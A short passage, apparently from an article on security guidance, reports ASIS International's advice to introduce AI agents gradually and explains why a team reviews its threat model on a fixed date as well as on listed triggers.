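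According to ASIS International, the guidance advises organisations to introduce agents gradually, starting with low-risk tasks, and to "continuously assess" them against evolving threat models. A list of triggers isn't enough for this, because some changes happen outside the company. For example, a hosting provider may shorten the time customers have to reverse a deletion, or a package may pass to a new maintainer. The team therefore also needs to review the threat model on a fixed date, even if nothing on its list has changed.
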